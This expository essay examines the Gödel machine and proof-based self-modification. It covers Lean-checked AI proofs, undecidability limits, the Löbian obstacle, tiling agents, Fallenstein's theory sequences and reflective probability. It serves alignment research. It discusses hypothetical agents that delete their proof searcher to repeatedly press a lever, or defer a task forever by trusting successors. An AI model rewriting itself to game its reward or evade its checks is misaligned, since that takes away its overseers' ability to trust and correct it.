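AI systems can also write proofs that a machine can check, as a Gödel machine would require. The usual language for this is Lean, whose checker verifies each step. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a rule of thumb that people needed 40 hours to translate one page of an undergraduate textbook into Lean. He estimates that the 166-page Navier-Stokes paper would have taken people 132,800 hours, whereas OpenAI translated it in 17 hours.

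Theorems about programs and their running times are the most relevant to self-modification, and they used to be especially awkward to formalise. In June 2026 a post on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog, Computational Complexity (2026), reported that no AI would produce a full Lean proof of a trivial fact about the class P. Four months later OpenAI had a Lean proof of a theorem about how fast a program can run, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

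The new systems are fast because they treat some techniques as more likely than others of the same length. A model trained on human mathematics tries steps that resemble those in successful proofs. In BIOPS terms, it has a much better P(w). If it writes a given proof once in a thousand attempts, 1/P(w) is 1,000 instead of 2¹²⁰.

This progress supports the earlier conclusion about prior knowledge. Scientific American reports that the Navier-Stokes proof used forcing, an approach that mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. AI systems are now also building the kind of library Schmidhuber called for in his closing question. As Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the company Axiom used AI agents to turn the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Later proofs can cite the translated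 theorems instead of deriving them again.

### Using such a system in a Gödel machine

A designer could make one of these AI systems the initial proof searcher. The AI system wouldn't have to be reliable, because the machine would check each proof and reject invalid ones. The designer could also keep BIOPS's theoretical guarantee by giving BIOPS half of the search time. The search would then take at most twice as long as with BIOPS alone. The estimate of 10³⁶ steps is therefore an argument against starting with BIOPS and little prior knowledge, but not against proof-based self-modification in general.

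The check must be reliable, though, and must apply to the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that about 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean code, and that the three OpenAI withdrew over a sign error did not. But Lean itself has had a soundness bug. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Xena also counts about 38 results, out of 290 with Lean code, where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. A Gödel machine would not make this mistake, because it accepts only a proof whose final line has the exact form of the target theorem. It could still go wrong if its axioms describe it incorrectly, and a bug in its checker could be more harmful than one in Lean, since the machine acts on a proof without waiting for anyone to read it.

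A proof also has to cost much less than the rewrite saves. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI solved ten long-standing problems for less than $2,000 each, though the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. A rewrite that cuts 1% from a $10 million computing bill saves $100,000, which would easily justify a proof at that price but not one that costs millions.

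A harder problem is that the AI systems proved these results about mathematics, whereas a target theorem is partly about what the machine's own searcher would find later. BIOPS's timetable answers part of that question. On the computer described above, no technique of 15 or more instructions will get even three steps in a century, so the machine can ignore all of those. A trained neural network has no such timetable, so to show that it would not soon find a better rewrite, the machine would have to prove something about the future output of a program with billions of learned parameters. Replacing BIOPS with a neural network could therefore make the target theorem much harder to prove, even though it would make most proofs much easier to find.

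## What do undecidability results rule out?

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem guarantees that some true statements have no proof, so no proof searcher can prove them, however fast it is. Two later theorems, by Henry Gordon Rice and Manuel Blum, limit what any program can determine about the behaviour and speed of other programs.

### Useful rewrites that have no proof

Gödel's theorem applies to any consistent formal system that contains ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Every such system has a statement it can neither prove nor disprove. The Gödel machine's axioms, A, form such a system if they are consistent.

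To prove the theorem, Gödel gave each statement and each proof a number, so that claims about proofs became claims about numbers. He then constructed a statement, G, that is equivalent to "A has no proof of G". If A proved G, one could check that proof line by line. A can reproduce any such finite check, so it would also prove that a proof of G exists. But that is the negation of G, so A would be inconsistent. A consistent A therefore has no proof of G, which means that G is true. (To show that A can't prove the negation either, one needs a slightly stronger assumption or a modified G.)

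An unprovable statement can make it impossible to prove that a useful rewrite is an improvement. Suppose a machine's current routine sorts a list of n items in n² steps. A candidate routine first spends n steps searching for a proof in A of the unprovable statement G. If it finds none, it sorts the list in about n log n steps; if it finds one, it takes n³ steps. The search never succeeds, so the candidate is faster on every long list. But a proof of this in A would also yield a proof that the search never succeeds, and hence a proof of G. A machine that needs a guarantee for lists of every length must therefore reject the rewrite.

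Nobody would write such a routine in practice. Gödel's theorem shows that some useful rewrites have no proof, but not that they are common or that any of them matter. The axioms also affect which rewrites are unprovable. Adding G as an axiom would let the machine justify this rewrite, although the larger system would have an unprovable statement of its own.

Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove useful, but replies that people cannot do much either when no proof exists. That is true of people who insist on proof, but engineers often adopt a change because it worked in tests. They would probably adopt a sorting routine without such a proof after timing it on a few thousand lists. A Gödel machine can use test results as premises, but it also needs axioms that justify generalizing from them. Without those axioms, it will miss improvements that a less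 demanding system would keep.

### No general test of improvement

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, is about the behaviour of programs, meaning which output, if any, they give for each input. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. "Gives more right answers than the current version" is usually such a property. The theorem doesn't apply to "has fewer than a hundred instructions", which concerns the program's text and is easy for a program to check.

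The proof relies on Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program M and input w, whether M stops on w. Suppose some program H could. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. If the answer is yes, D runs forever, and if it is no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H's answer says, so H is wrong about D.

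Suppose the current program answers some inputs correctly and others incorrectly, and a program q answers all of them correctly. For any program M and input w, one can write a candidate that first runs M on w and then, if M stops, runs q on the candidate's own input. If M stops on w, the candidate gives the same answers as q, so it is an improvement. If M never stops, the candidate never answers, so it is worse than the current program. A program that could always tell whether a candidate is an improvement could therefore decide whether any M stops on any w, which no program can do.

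Rice's theorem does not cover running times, but a similar argument does. If the candidate in the sorting example runs the first n steps of M on w instead of searching for a proof of G, it is faster on all long lists only if M never stops.

Zhang and colleagues likewise prove that improvement is undecidable in general for their version of a self-improving program. But a Gödel machine needs only a proof about one rewrite at a time, not a way to decide every case, and it can leave its code alone when it finds no proof.

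Schmidhuber suggests that, on an extreme reading of Rice's theorem, only trivial improvements may be provably useful, though scientists would not call many of them trivial. He concedes too much, because one can still prove nontrivial facts about particular programs, such as that a 30-step network sorts any nine numbers.

### Functions with no fastest program

Blum's 1967 speed-up theorem creates a different problem, because it shows that some functions have no fastest program. One version gives a function f that assigns yes or no to every whole number. For any program that computes f in t steps, another computes it in at most log₂ t steps on all but finitely many inputs. A third program speeds up the second in the same way, and so on forever. The theorem also holds for speed-ups much larger than logarithmic ones.

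To construct f, number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let h(k) be a tower of k twos. For instance, h(3) is 2^(2²), or 16, and h(5) has 19,729 digits. For each n in turn, find the lowest-numbered program i ≤ n that answers n within h(n − i) steps and is not yet crossed off. Let f(n) be the opposite of its answer, and cross that program off. If there is no such program, let f(n) be "no".

If program i took at most h(n − i) steps on infinitely many inputs, the construction would eventually reach it and make f differ from its output. So any program i that computes f must take more than h(n − i) steps on all but finitely many inputs.

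But a program can compute f faster if it already contains some of the results. Among the first v programs, the construction crosses off only finitely many, so a finite table can list which ones and when. A program with this table doesn't have to run the first v programs and needs to run each of the others for at most h(n − v) steps. If v is i + 2, the new program is exponentially faster than program i on all but finitely many inputs. Increasing v by one removes one level from the tower, and this can continue indefinitely because larger inputs have taller towers.

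The tables exist, but no general method can produce them, because the construction might still cross off a program at some later n. Blum proved in 1971 that no program can turn every program for such a function into one that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs.

So f has no fastest program, and a machine that waited to find one would wait forever. This doesn't contradict Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which only compares switching now with continuing to search. In one respect, Blum's theorem supports the ideal, because f allows an endless series of improvements.

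The machine can't prove all of these speed-ups, however. Hutter's HSEARCH takes at most a constant factor longer, plus a fixed number of steps, than any program that provably computes f. But every program for f can be sped up, including HSEARCH, so some programs for f are exponentially faster than HSEARCH on all but finitely many inputs. Those programs can't be proved to compute f, because HSEARCH would then be nearly as fast as they are. With a fixed, sound set of axioms, the machine therefore eventually runs out of large speed-ups it can prove, even though faster programs for f always exist.

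Blum's theorem applies to an artificial function, and doesn't show that sorting, or any other ordinary task, lacks a fastest program. The speed-ups may also begin only at inputs too large for any real machine.

### Proving a method optimal in one model

For some ordinary tasks, mathematicians can prove how fast the best method is, at least under a particular way of counting steps. The Fourier transform, for example, converts N samples of a signal into the strengths of N frequencies. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform (FFT), takes about N log N operations. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, writes that this had been the benchmark since 1965, and that it had long been an open question whether the log N factor was necessary.

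Theorists usually study this question with linear circuits, in which each operation multiplies two earlier values by constants and adds the results. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that such a circuit needs about N log N operations if no constant is larger than one. *An Omega((n log n)/R) Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation* (2014) gives a bound that weakens as R increases, where R measures how sensitive the computation may be to small errors.

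In November 2026 OpenAI proved that, with no limits on the constants, the minimum circuit size is about N√(log N), give or take an arbitrarily small power of log N. Maier explains that one half of the proof gives a circuit of about this size, and the other shows that no circuit can be substantially smaller. OpenAI also wrote both halves in Lean.

So undecidability in general doesn't rule out a proof of near-optimality in a particular case. But the proof applies only to the model of computation it assumes. A self-improving program that relied on Morgenstern's theorem would have concluded that its FFT could be improved only slightly, even if its hardware could handle larger constants than the theorem allows. The new result also doesn't predict real running times well, because the model ignores the time spent moving data. Maier estimates that even if moving data took no time, the new method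 would be at most four or five times faster on a million samples.

An OpenAI model found a method for multiplying n-bit whole numbers in about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 2⁻¹⁸². The saving over the earlier n log n method is far too small to matter in practice, but it shows that n log n was not the limit. Harvey (2026), who helped to find the earlier method, recalls in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that n log n was widely believed to be optimal.

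### Systems that keep modifying themselves

A program that has a desirable property now may lose it the next time it modifies itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) studies whether such a loss can be predicted. The paper represents self-modification by a *transition operator*, Φ, a computable function that takes the number of any program and returns the number of its successor. Starting from program x₀, it gives x₁ = Φ(x₀), x₂ = Φ(x₁), and so on.

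Let P be a property of a program's behaviour, such as giving an answer to every input. Φ preserves the status of P for program x if x and Φ(x) either both have P or both lack it. The paper's main theorem on self-modification is that no program can decide, for every x, whether Φ does this. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The program that never answers anything lacks P, and so does its successor.
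- At least one program has P but has a successor that lacks it.
- Programs that behave identically have successors that behave identically.

The proof uses Rice's theorem a second time. By the third assumption, whether Φ preserves the status of P for x depends only on how x behaves, so preservation is a behavioural property. The program that never answers has this property, because it lacks P both before and after the change, but the program in the second assumption does not. The property is therefore non-trivial, so by Rice's theorem it is undecidable.

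The third assumption excludes many realistic systems. Two programs that behave identically, including a shared bug, may have successors that behave differently, because their code differs enough that a rewriting tool fixes the bug in one and misses it in the other.

Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that no program can decide whether P will survive the next change, even if the current program is known to have P. This does not follow in general. In the paper's example, a program has P if it answers every input, and its successor answers no input except possibly 0. The successor therefore always lacks P, so a program known to have P will lose it at the next change. The only undecidable question is whether the current program has P.

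Other transition operators do create the difficulty. Suppose the successor treats the original program's answer to input 0 as the text of a program M, and runs M before answering any input. An original that always outputs the text of M clearly answers every input, but its successor does so only if M halts, and no general method can decide whether a program halts.

The paper also concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only if the system's behaviour eventually stops changing. This doesn't follow for self-modification in general either. Suppose P is the property of sorting every list of nine numbers correctly, and each change adds a routine for one more length without altering the routine for nine. The behaviour changes at every step, but one short proof shows that P will always hold. The theorem is a serious obstacle to certifying arbitrary changes, but a designer can restrict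 which changes are allowed.

### Allowing only verifiable changes

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a designer can avoid the theorem by limiting Φ to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement. A designer can also require the system to supply a proof of safety before it acts. Checking the proof can be fast, but the system must give up safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

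For some restricted classes of programs, a test can decide every case. *The gate of self-address* (Sifnaios, 2026) gives two examples. The first is programs whose behaviour depends on statements in Presburger arithmetic, which includes addition of whole numbers but not multiplication. A known procedure decides whether any such statement is true. The second is systems of n on-off variables that change by a fixed rule. Such a system has at most 2ⁿ states, so it must start repeating itself within 2ⁿ steps, and running it for that long shows everything it will ever do.

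Sifnaios also proves that adding a single instruction makes such classes undecidable. The instruction gives a system access to the test's verdict on that same system, so the system can do the opposite of what the verdict predicts. Limiting the number of rounds of such queries makes the question decidable again, but the verdict may keep changing as the limit rises. Deciding whether the verdicts eventually settle is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

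This limits how far a designer can use restricted classes in a Gödel machine, whose rewrites may read and change the proof searcher. The designer could prevent candidates from accessing the acceptance rule, so that none can base its behaviour on the rule's output. But then the machine could no longer rewrite every part of itself.

### A machine with a finite life

Schmidhuber also replies that Rice's theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a Gödel machine will meet only a limited number of events in its lifetime. In the sorting example, if the machine will never receive a list of more than a billion items, it can run the search for a proof of G for a billion steps and confirm that the search finds nothing. That proves that the candidate will be faster on every long list the machine could receive, even though A cannot prove G. The same method works for any program M in the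 version based on the halting problem. Blum's theorem is also no longer an obstacle, because a finite set of inputs does not allow an endless series of speed-ups.

Gumbau Mezquita agrees that exhaustive search can settle questions about one fixed, finite system, but objects that a self-modifying system needs a guarantee for any configuration it might adopt next. The objection relies on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, which implies that no program can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether that statement holds in all finite structures. The objection applies to a machine that can add memory without limit, but not to one whose memory and lifetime have fixed upper limits, because such a machine has only finitely many possible configurations.

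Even when a system has a finite number of possible states, checking them all may be infeasible. A memory of only 300 bits has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. One could in principle work out the best move in each, but no computer could go through them all.

A proof can sometimes avoid the need to check every case. For example, if a sorting network with nine inputs correctly sorts all 512 lists of zeros and ones, it also sorts all 362,880 orders of nine different numbers. But the fact that a system runs for a limited time doesn't guarantee that such a shortcut exists for a particular rewrite of its code.

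Expected utility can be uncomputable even if the machine has a finite life. If the environment axioms allow every world that a program could generate, the machine faces the same problem as AIXI. Even the probability of the next input depends on which of infinitely many programs eventually produce an output. Schmidhuber's alternative, the *Speed Prior*, gives low probability to worlds that are hard to compute, which allows a program to make near-optimal predictions. But this guarantee depends on the assumption that the real world is not hard to compute.

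The finite-life reply also excludes unbounded improvement, which was part of the original ideal, because a machine with a fixed last step can make only finitely many improvements. If the machine could extend its life and memory without limit, some questions about its rewrites would again concern infinitely many inputs, and it could no longer settle them by checking every case.

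## Why can a proof-based agent not fully trust a successor like itself?

A machine that improves itself repeatedly has to approve successors that will keep changing themselves. If those successors also act on proofs, the machine must decide in advance whether to rely on proofs they haven't found yet. This is difficult even if the successors use the same axioms and proof checker.

### An agent that checks suggestions

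Fallenstein and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), study the difficulty in a design simpler than the Gödel machine. Their *suggester-verifier* agent makes one observation and takes one action. A fallback policy gives it a default action, which may be to do nothing, for each observation. A component called the suggester can propose another action, but must prove in a fixed formal system, T, that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, and the default action if it isn't.

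The suggester doesn't need to be reliable, because the agent ignores any suggestion that lacks a valid proof. If everything T proves is true, the agent never does worse in expectation than its default. The designers can see this from the design without knowing what the suggester will propose.

In this model, a self-modification is an ordinary action, because an action includes the state it leaves the agent in. Suppose a delivery robot can install a faster suggester and keep everything else. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and the robot's default, leaving its code alone, is worth 0.8. After the installation, its road will be clear with probability 80% and blocked otherwise. The successor's default is worth 0.9 on a clear road and 0.4 on a blocked one, for an average of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. So the installation is at least as good as leaving the code alone if the successor never does worse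 than its own default.

To prove that, the robot could try to repeat the designers' argument:

1. The successor always takes either its default action or an action that T proves to be at least as good.
2. If T proves that an action is at least as good as the default, then it is.
3. Therefore the successor never does worse than its default.

The first statement follows from the successor's code, and the third follows from the other two. But the robot's proofs are all in T, so T would have to prove the second statement, which is about T's own reliability.

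The robot has no such trouble with a proof it already holds. If it has a proof in T that a shortcut is as good as the usual road, it needs no further assurance. With only two possible observations, it could also run the new suggester on both and check the results. A real agent may face far too many observations for this, and it would have to do all of its successor's thinking beforehand. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes the alternative as the *Vingean principle*, which says that an agent should be able to trust a successor because of the successor's general properties, without predicting what it will do. The principle matters most for the successors discussed in MIRI's *New report* (2015), which may be far more intelligent than the agent that builds them.

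### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

The robot's second statement has the form "if T proves φ, then φ", where φ is a claim about an action. The designers could try to supply it by adding an axiom of this form to T for every statement φ, starting, for example, from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for nearly all ordinary mathematics. They can write down such a theory even though its new axioms refer to the theory that contains them.

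But one of the new axioms is "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". T also proves that 0 is not 1, so it proves that it has no proof of 0 = 1. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including 0 = 1, so T has proved its own consistency.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent formal system covered by his first theorem can prove its own consistency. The proof of the first theorem shows that if such a system T is consistent, then G, the statement equivalent to "T has no proof of G", is true. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent T cannot do.

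The extended theory is therefore inconsistent. It would prove that driving into a river is at least as good as taking the usual road, and the robot's checker would accept the proof.

Adding the axioms only for claims about actions, and leaving out 0 = 1, still fails because of Löb's theorem (Martin Löb, 1955). The theorem states that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ.

To see why, suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and let T* be T with the extra axiom that φ is false. T* can then prove that T has no proof of φ. But T has no proof of φ exactly when T* is consistent, because a contradiction in T* would give T a proof of φ by contradiction. So T* proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, T* must then be inconsistent, which means T proves φ.

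The robot needs its second statement for every observation and every action. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is at least as good as the successor's default, whatever the successor observes. The default would therefore be the worst possible policy, and the robot could justify any action.

If T is ordinary ZFC, which mathematicians generally believe to be consistent, the robot doesn't make this mistake. But it no longer has the second statement, so it cannot use the argument to approve a successor whose only difference is a faster suggester. This is the Löbian obstacle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013.

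According to *Self-referential theories* (2020), an idealised machine that knows only true things and can reason about arithmetic and itself cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness. It can know that it is truthful and has some code, as long as it doesn't know which code. This exception doesn't apply to a Gödel machine, because its axioms include a complete description of its initial program.

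### The agent that never presses the button

Too much trust can also make an agent fail in a way that has little to do with formal logic. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that a button gets pressed, no matter when. At each step, it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step, with the same code.

In the *procrastination paradox*, the agent reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so it is fine to wait. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

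In the suggester-verifier model, the agent presses the button by default, which has a utility of 1. Waiting has the same utility as whatever the agent does next. If it presses next, that utility is 1. If it waits again, it must have a proof that waiting is worth at least 1, and an agent that trusts its future proofs concludes that this is true. It can therefore prove now that waiting is worth at least 1, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at every step, with each decision to wait justified by the next, so the agent never presses the button.

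A deadline would prevent this. If the button stopped working after step 100, the agent at step 100 would have no later step to rely on. Making later presses less valuable would also help. If the agent valued a press at the next step at only 0.99, it would have a reason to press now. The paradox arises only if the task can always wait and there is always a later step. A machine that could keep improving without limit might be in that position, because it could always build a better successor first and leave the task to it.

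An agent that uses ZFC cannot prove that its future proofs are reliable, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button by default. The Löbian obstacle is useful here because it prevents the agent from putting off the task. A designer who removes the obstacle by giving the agent more trust in its successors may bring the paradox back.

### Successors with weaker theories

One way to avoid Löb's theorem is to have each agent trust a theory weaker than its own. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let T₁ be ZFC with the added axioms "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. T₂ has the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. No theory in the series has such axioms about itself. Fallenstein and Soares note that all of these theories are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large infinite set.

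An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and cannot approve another successor in this way. Each successor also proves less than the one before. For example, T₁ proves that ZFC is consistent, but T₀ does not.

The designers could start with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ instead, which would allow a million rewrites. That might be enough for a machine with a finite life, and even the last successor would still have all of ZFC. But the series of approvals would eventually end, however high the starting index. Starting with a theory that contains every Tₙ wouldn't change this, because its first successor would have to use one particular Tₙ, with only n rewrites left.

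An unlimited series of successors would need an endless sequence of theories, each proving that the next can be trusted. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were looking for *tiling agents*, which approve successors with the same goals and the same kind of design, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. They found an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves that everything the next one proves is true. As Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, these theories are consistent but unsound. They prove, for instance, that ZFC contains a contradiction, which almost no mathematician believes. Agents that used them could also fall into the procrastination paradox, in which each agent leaves a button unpressed because it can prove that a later one will press it.

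Fallenstein replaced them with a sequence of sound theories that demand less trust. Each consists of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, and one more axiom:

Tₙ = PA + "if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent"

Any proof can be encoded as a number, as in Gödel's argument. For any particular n, PA can decode the number and confirm that it isn't a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The condition is needed even though every n should pass. Without it, a theory could reason about the whole sequence at once and prove its own consistency, and so would be inconsistent. The condition prevents this because PA can check the numbers only one at a time. It can't prove that all of them pass, since that would require proving ZFC consistent.

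T₀ is consistent if ZFC is. The proof first considers the case where ZFC is inconsistent. Some smallest number n then encodes a contradiction in ZFC, and the extra axiom of Tₙ has no effect, so Tₙ is just PA. The theory before it is PA plus the claim that PA is consistent, and so on back to T₀. ZFC can prove that every theory in such a finite chain is consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent, or equivalently that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. If T₀ did contain a contradiction, ZFC could prove that it did, and would therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent.

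Because Tₙ proves only that its successor's theory is consistent, an agent can rely on that theory for some kinds of statement but not others. It can rely on the theory for statements that a checkable condition holds for every number. "The AI never destroys the world" is such a statement if a program can determine, for each time t, whether the world has been destroyed by then. If the statement were false, a finite calculation would show when the destruction happened. The successor's theory could reproduce that calculation, so it would contradict itself if it also proved the statement. Since the theory is consistent, any statement of this form that it proves is true.

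"The button will eventually be pressed" is different because a consistent theory could still prove it even if no one ever presses the button, since no finite calculation can show that the button is never pressed. Fallenstein's restriction therefore allows trust in claims that a disaster will be avoided, but not the kind of trust that led the agent to put off pressing the button.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise reward, as long as later rewards count for less. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and the weights of successive steps are 1, ½, ¼ and so on. The rewards after the first eleven steps then add at most 1/1,024 to the total. If a rewrite were worse than the default by 0.01, adding up the first eleven weighted rewards would be enough to detect it. A smaller shortfall would take more steps to detect, but only finitely many. So if a program can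 calculate the expected rewards, the statement "This rewrite is at least as good as the default" has the required form, and an agent can approve an unlimited series of such rewrites.

The successors still lose a little strength, because each theory proves everything the next one does and also proves the next one consistent. But Fallenstein shows that the theories' *proof-theoretic ordinal*, a standard measure of strength, must stop declining after finitely many steps.

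This kind of trust can be strengthened only so far. *2-consistency* is a stronger condition than consistency that also rules out proving false claims that a button will eventually be pressed. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) state in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* that no program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next one 2-consistent.

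### What this means for the Gödel machine

In the suggester-verifier model, the default action can be very simple and so easy to compare with other actions. But a Gödel machine's default is to keep running its current program, which is itself a Gödel machine.

If the proposed successor uses the same axioms as the machine, the machine cannot generally prove that the successor will make only good rewrites. It also cannot generally prove the strict gain over the fallback that the target theorem requires, because a hidden contradiction in its axioms might lead the fallback to the best possible rewrite.

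The relaxed target theorem, which accepts a rewrite that is no worse than continuing, helps in one case, when the rewrite would leave every later step unchanged. Rewriting and continuing would then be equally good, and the machine could prove this without establishing whether its axioms are consistent. But a useful rewrite changes something, often including what the searcher finds and when. Unless the machine can work out those effects in detail, it again needs a general reason to trust its later proofs.

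Schmidhuber writes that the worry about destructive later self-changes is "fully taken care of", because the proof for the first change already covers them. That is correct. The Löbian obstacle doesn't contradict it, because his theorem is about what follows once the machine has proved a target theorem, whereas Fallenstein and Soares ask whether the machine can prove one.

Schmidhuber's argument, made from outside the machine, assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. The machine reasons inside those axioms, and by Gödel's second theorem it can't derive their consistency from them. If the designers add their consistency as an axiom at the start, the machine has a stronger set of axioms, whose own consistency it can't prove either.

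The obstacle affects which rewrites the machine is likely to make. A rewrite that keeps the proof searcher so that the machine can go on improving usually requires trust in future proofs, while one that deletes the searcher and repeatedly presses a lever does not. Schmidhuber expects the machine to keep searching for proofs in many cases, but those are the cases in which a target theorem is hardest to prove.

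### Does the obstacle matter outside formal logic?

One objection is that the obstacle affects only agents that insist on formal proof, and that nobody needs to build such an agent. Programmers replace software every day without proving that the new version's reasoning is sound.

Yudkowsky considers proof because small risks add up. If each self-modification has an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the agent's goals, the chance of ruining them at least once in a thousand modifications is about 63%. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 forum post that introduced his work with Herreshoff, argues that statistical tests are therefore unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe. If the axioms are true, a proof adds no such risk at each step, but a false axiom could make all the proofs unreliable at once. The post also argues that proof suits the early stages of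 self-modification because computer chips behave very predictably.

An agent could also choose successors that are easy to verify. Programmers prove useful facts about particular programs, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent an agent from doing the same for its next version. This works if the agent understands in detail what the next version does. It helps less with the millionth version, which an intermediate version may have built using principles the first agent doesn't know. The first agent would have to argue that each version builds only safe successors, which requires it to trust their reasoning.

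Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they point out that the button argument applies to any agent that trusts its successor's reasoning enough, whether or not it uses formal proofs. They also report that a system that used probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle had almost the same procrastination paradox. Demski and colleagues note that Löb's theorem itself does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. The case for a wider problem therefore depends more on the button argument than on the theorem.

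Yudkowsky accepts that the formal model is very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compares the problem to chess, where someone who couldn't describe a method for perfect play even with unlimited computing power would not understand the game well enough to write a practical program. A commenter replied that there are so many possible models of AI that work on any one of them is very unlikely to prove relevant. Yudkowsky's argument does seem weaker for self-improvement than for chess, whose rules everyone knows in advance.

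The designers can also avoid much of the obstacle by building an agent that may replace its suggester at any time without a proof but can never alter its checker or its fallback policy. They would rely on their own belief that T is sound, which T can't prove. In the suggester-verifier model, the choice of suggester can make the agent do much better than its default but can't make it do worse. Such an agent could keep improving its search as long as better suggesters exist, but it would not be a Gödel machine, which can rewrite its checker too.

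## Do weaker kinds of trust remove the obstacle?

A Gödel machine that keeps its proof searcher needs a general reason to trust its later proofs, and it can't derive one from its own axioms. People rely on reasoning they can't prove reliable, including their own, because they think it is probably right. A machine might do the same if it could assign probabilities to its own future conclusions. Or it might only need to trust conclusions within some limit, such as those with proofs up to a certain length.

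### Probabilities about probabilities

Defining truth has a limit much like the one on proof. The logician Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that no language expressive enough for arithmetic can define which of its own sentences are true. If it could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "This sentence is not true", which is a contradiction because that sentence would be true exactly when it was not true.

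Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found in 2013 that probabilities can avoid this problem. According to the extract in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a language can contain its own "subjective probability" function. Let P(φ) be the probability that an agent assigns to the statement φ, and let P("φ") be the agent's own expression for that number. Their *reflection principle* is

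if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P("φ") < b) = 1

An agent that gives rain a 72% chance is therefore certain that it gives rain a chance between 71% and 73%, or between 71.99% and 72.01%, but it may not know the exact number. Yudkowsky's forum post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the agent assigned it 20%, it would be certain that the statement was true, so it would have to assign 100%. If it assigned 40%, it would be certain that the statement was false, so it would have to assign 0%. That leaves exactly 30%. The agent can then be certain that its figure is very close to 30%, but it doesn't know whether the figure is below 30%.

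The proof shows that a suitable P exists but does not give a way to calculate it. No program could calculate P even roughly, because P assigns 1 to every provable statement and 0 to every disprovable one, and no program that always stops can separate those two groups. Yudkowsky also cautioned that nobody had yet worked out how a self-modifying agent would use P to get past the Löbian obstacle.

### The button again

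The procrastination paradox soon reappeared in Christiano's logic. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) mentions a technical report in which Fallenstein examined the problem. A forum post, *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, confirms that the paradox affects the logic and works through a similar case involving a *reflective oracle*. This device gives probabilities for what programs will output, even when those programs consult the oracle themselves.

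Suppose each agent in an endless line can press a button or leave it to the next agent. Let Bᵢ be the statement that agent i or a later agent presses the button. If agent i assigns Bᵢ₊₁ a probability below 1, it must press. If it assigns Bᵢ₊₁ probability 1, pressing and waiting look equally good, so it may do either.

Suppose the oracle gave some Bᵢ a probability below 1. Bᵢ₊₁ can't be more likely than Bᵢ, so its probability would also be below 1, and agent i would have to press. But then Bᵢ would be certain. So the oracle must give every Bᵢ a probability of 1, which leaves every agent free to wait. If they all wait, they are all certain of something false, even though the oracle's probabilities are consistent with one another.

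Proof-based agents have a similar problem. Yudkowsky describes a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about any endless series of theories that extend Peano arithmetic, where each theory proves the next one sound. The theorem shows that such theories can hold only in number systems with extra numbers larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. In these systems, somebody can press the button at a step numbered by one of the extra numbers, which no clock will ever reach.

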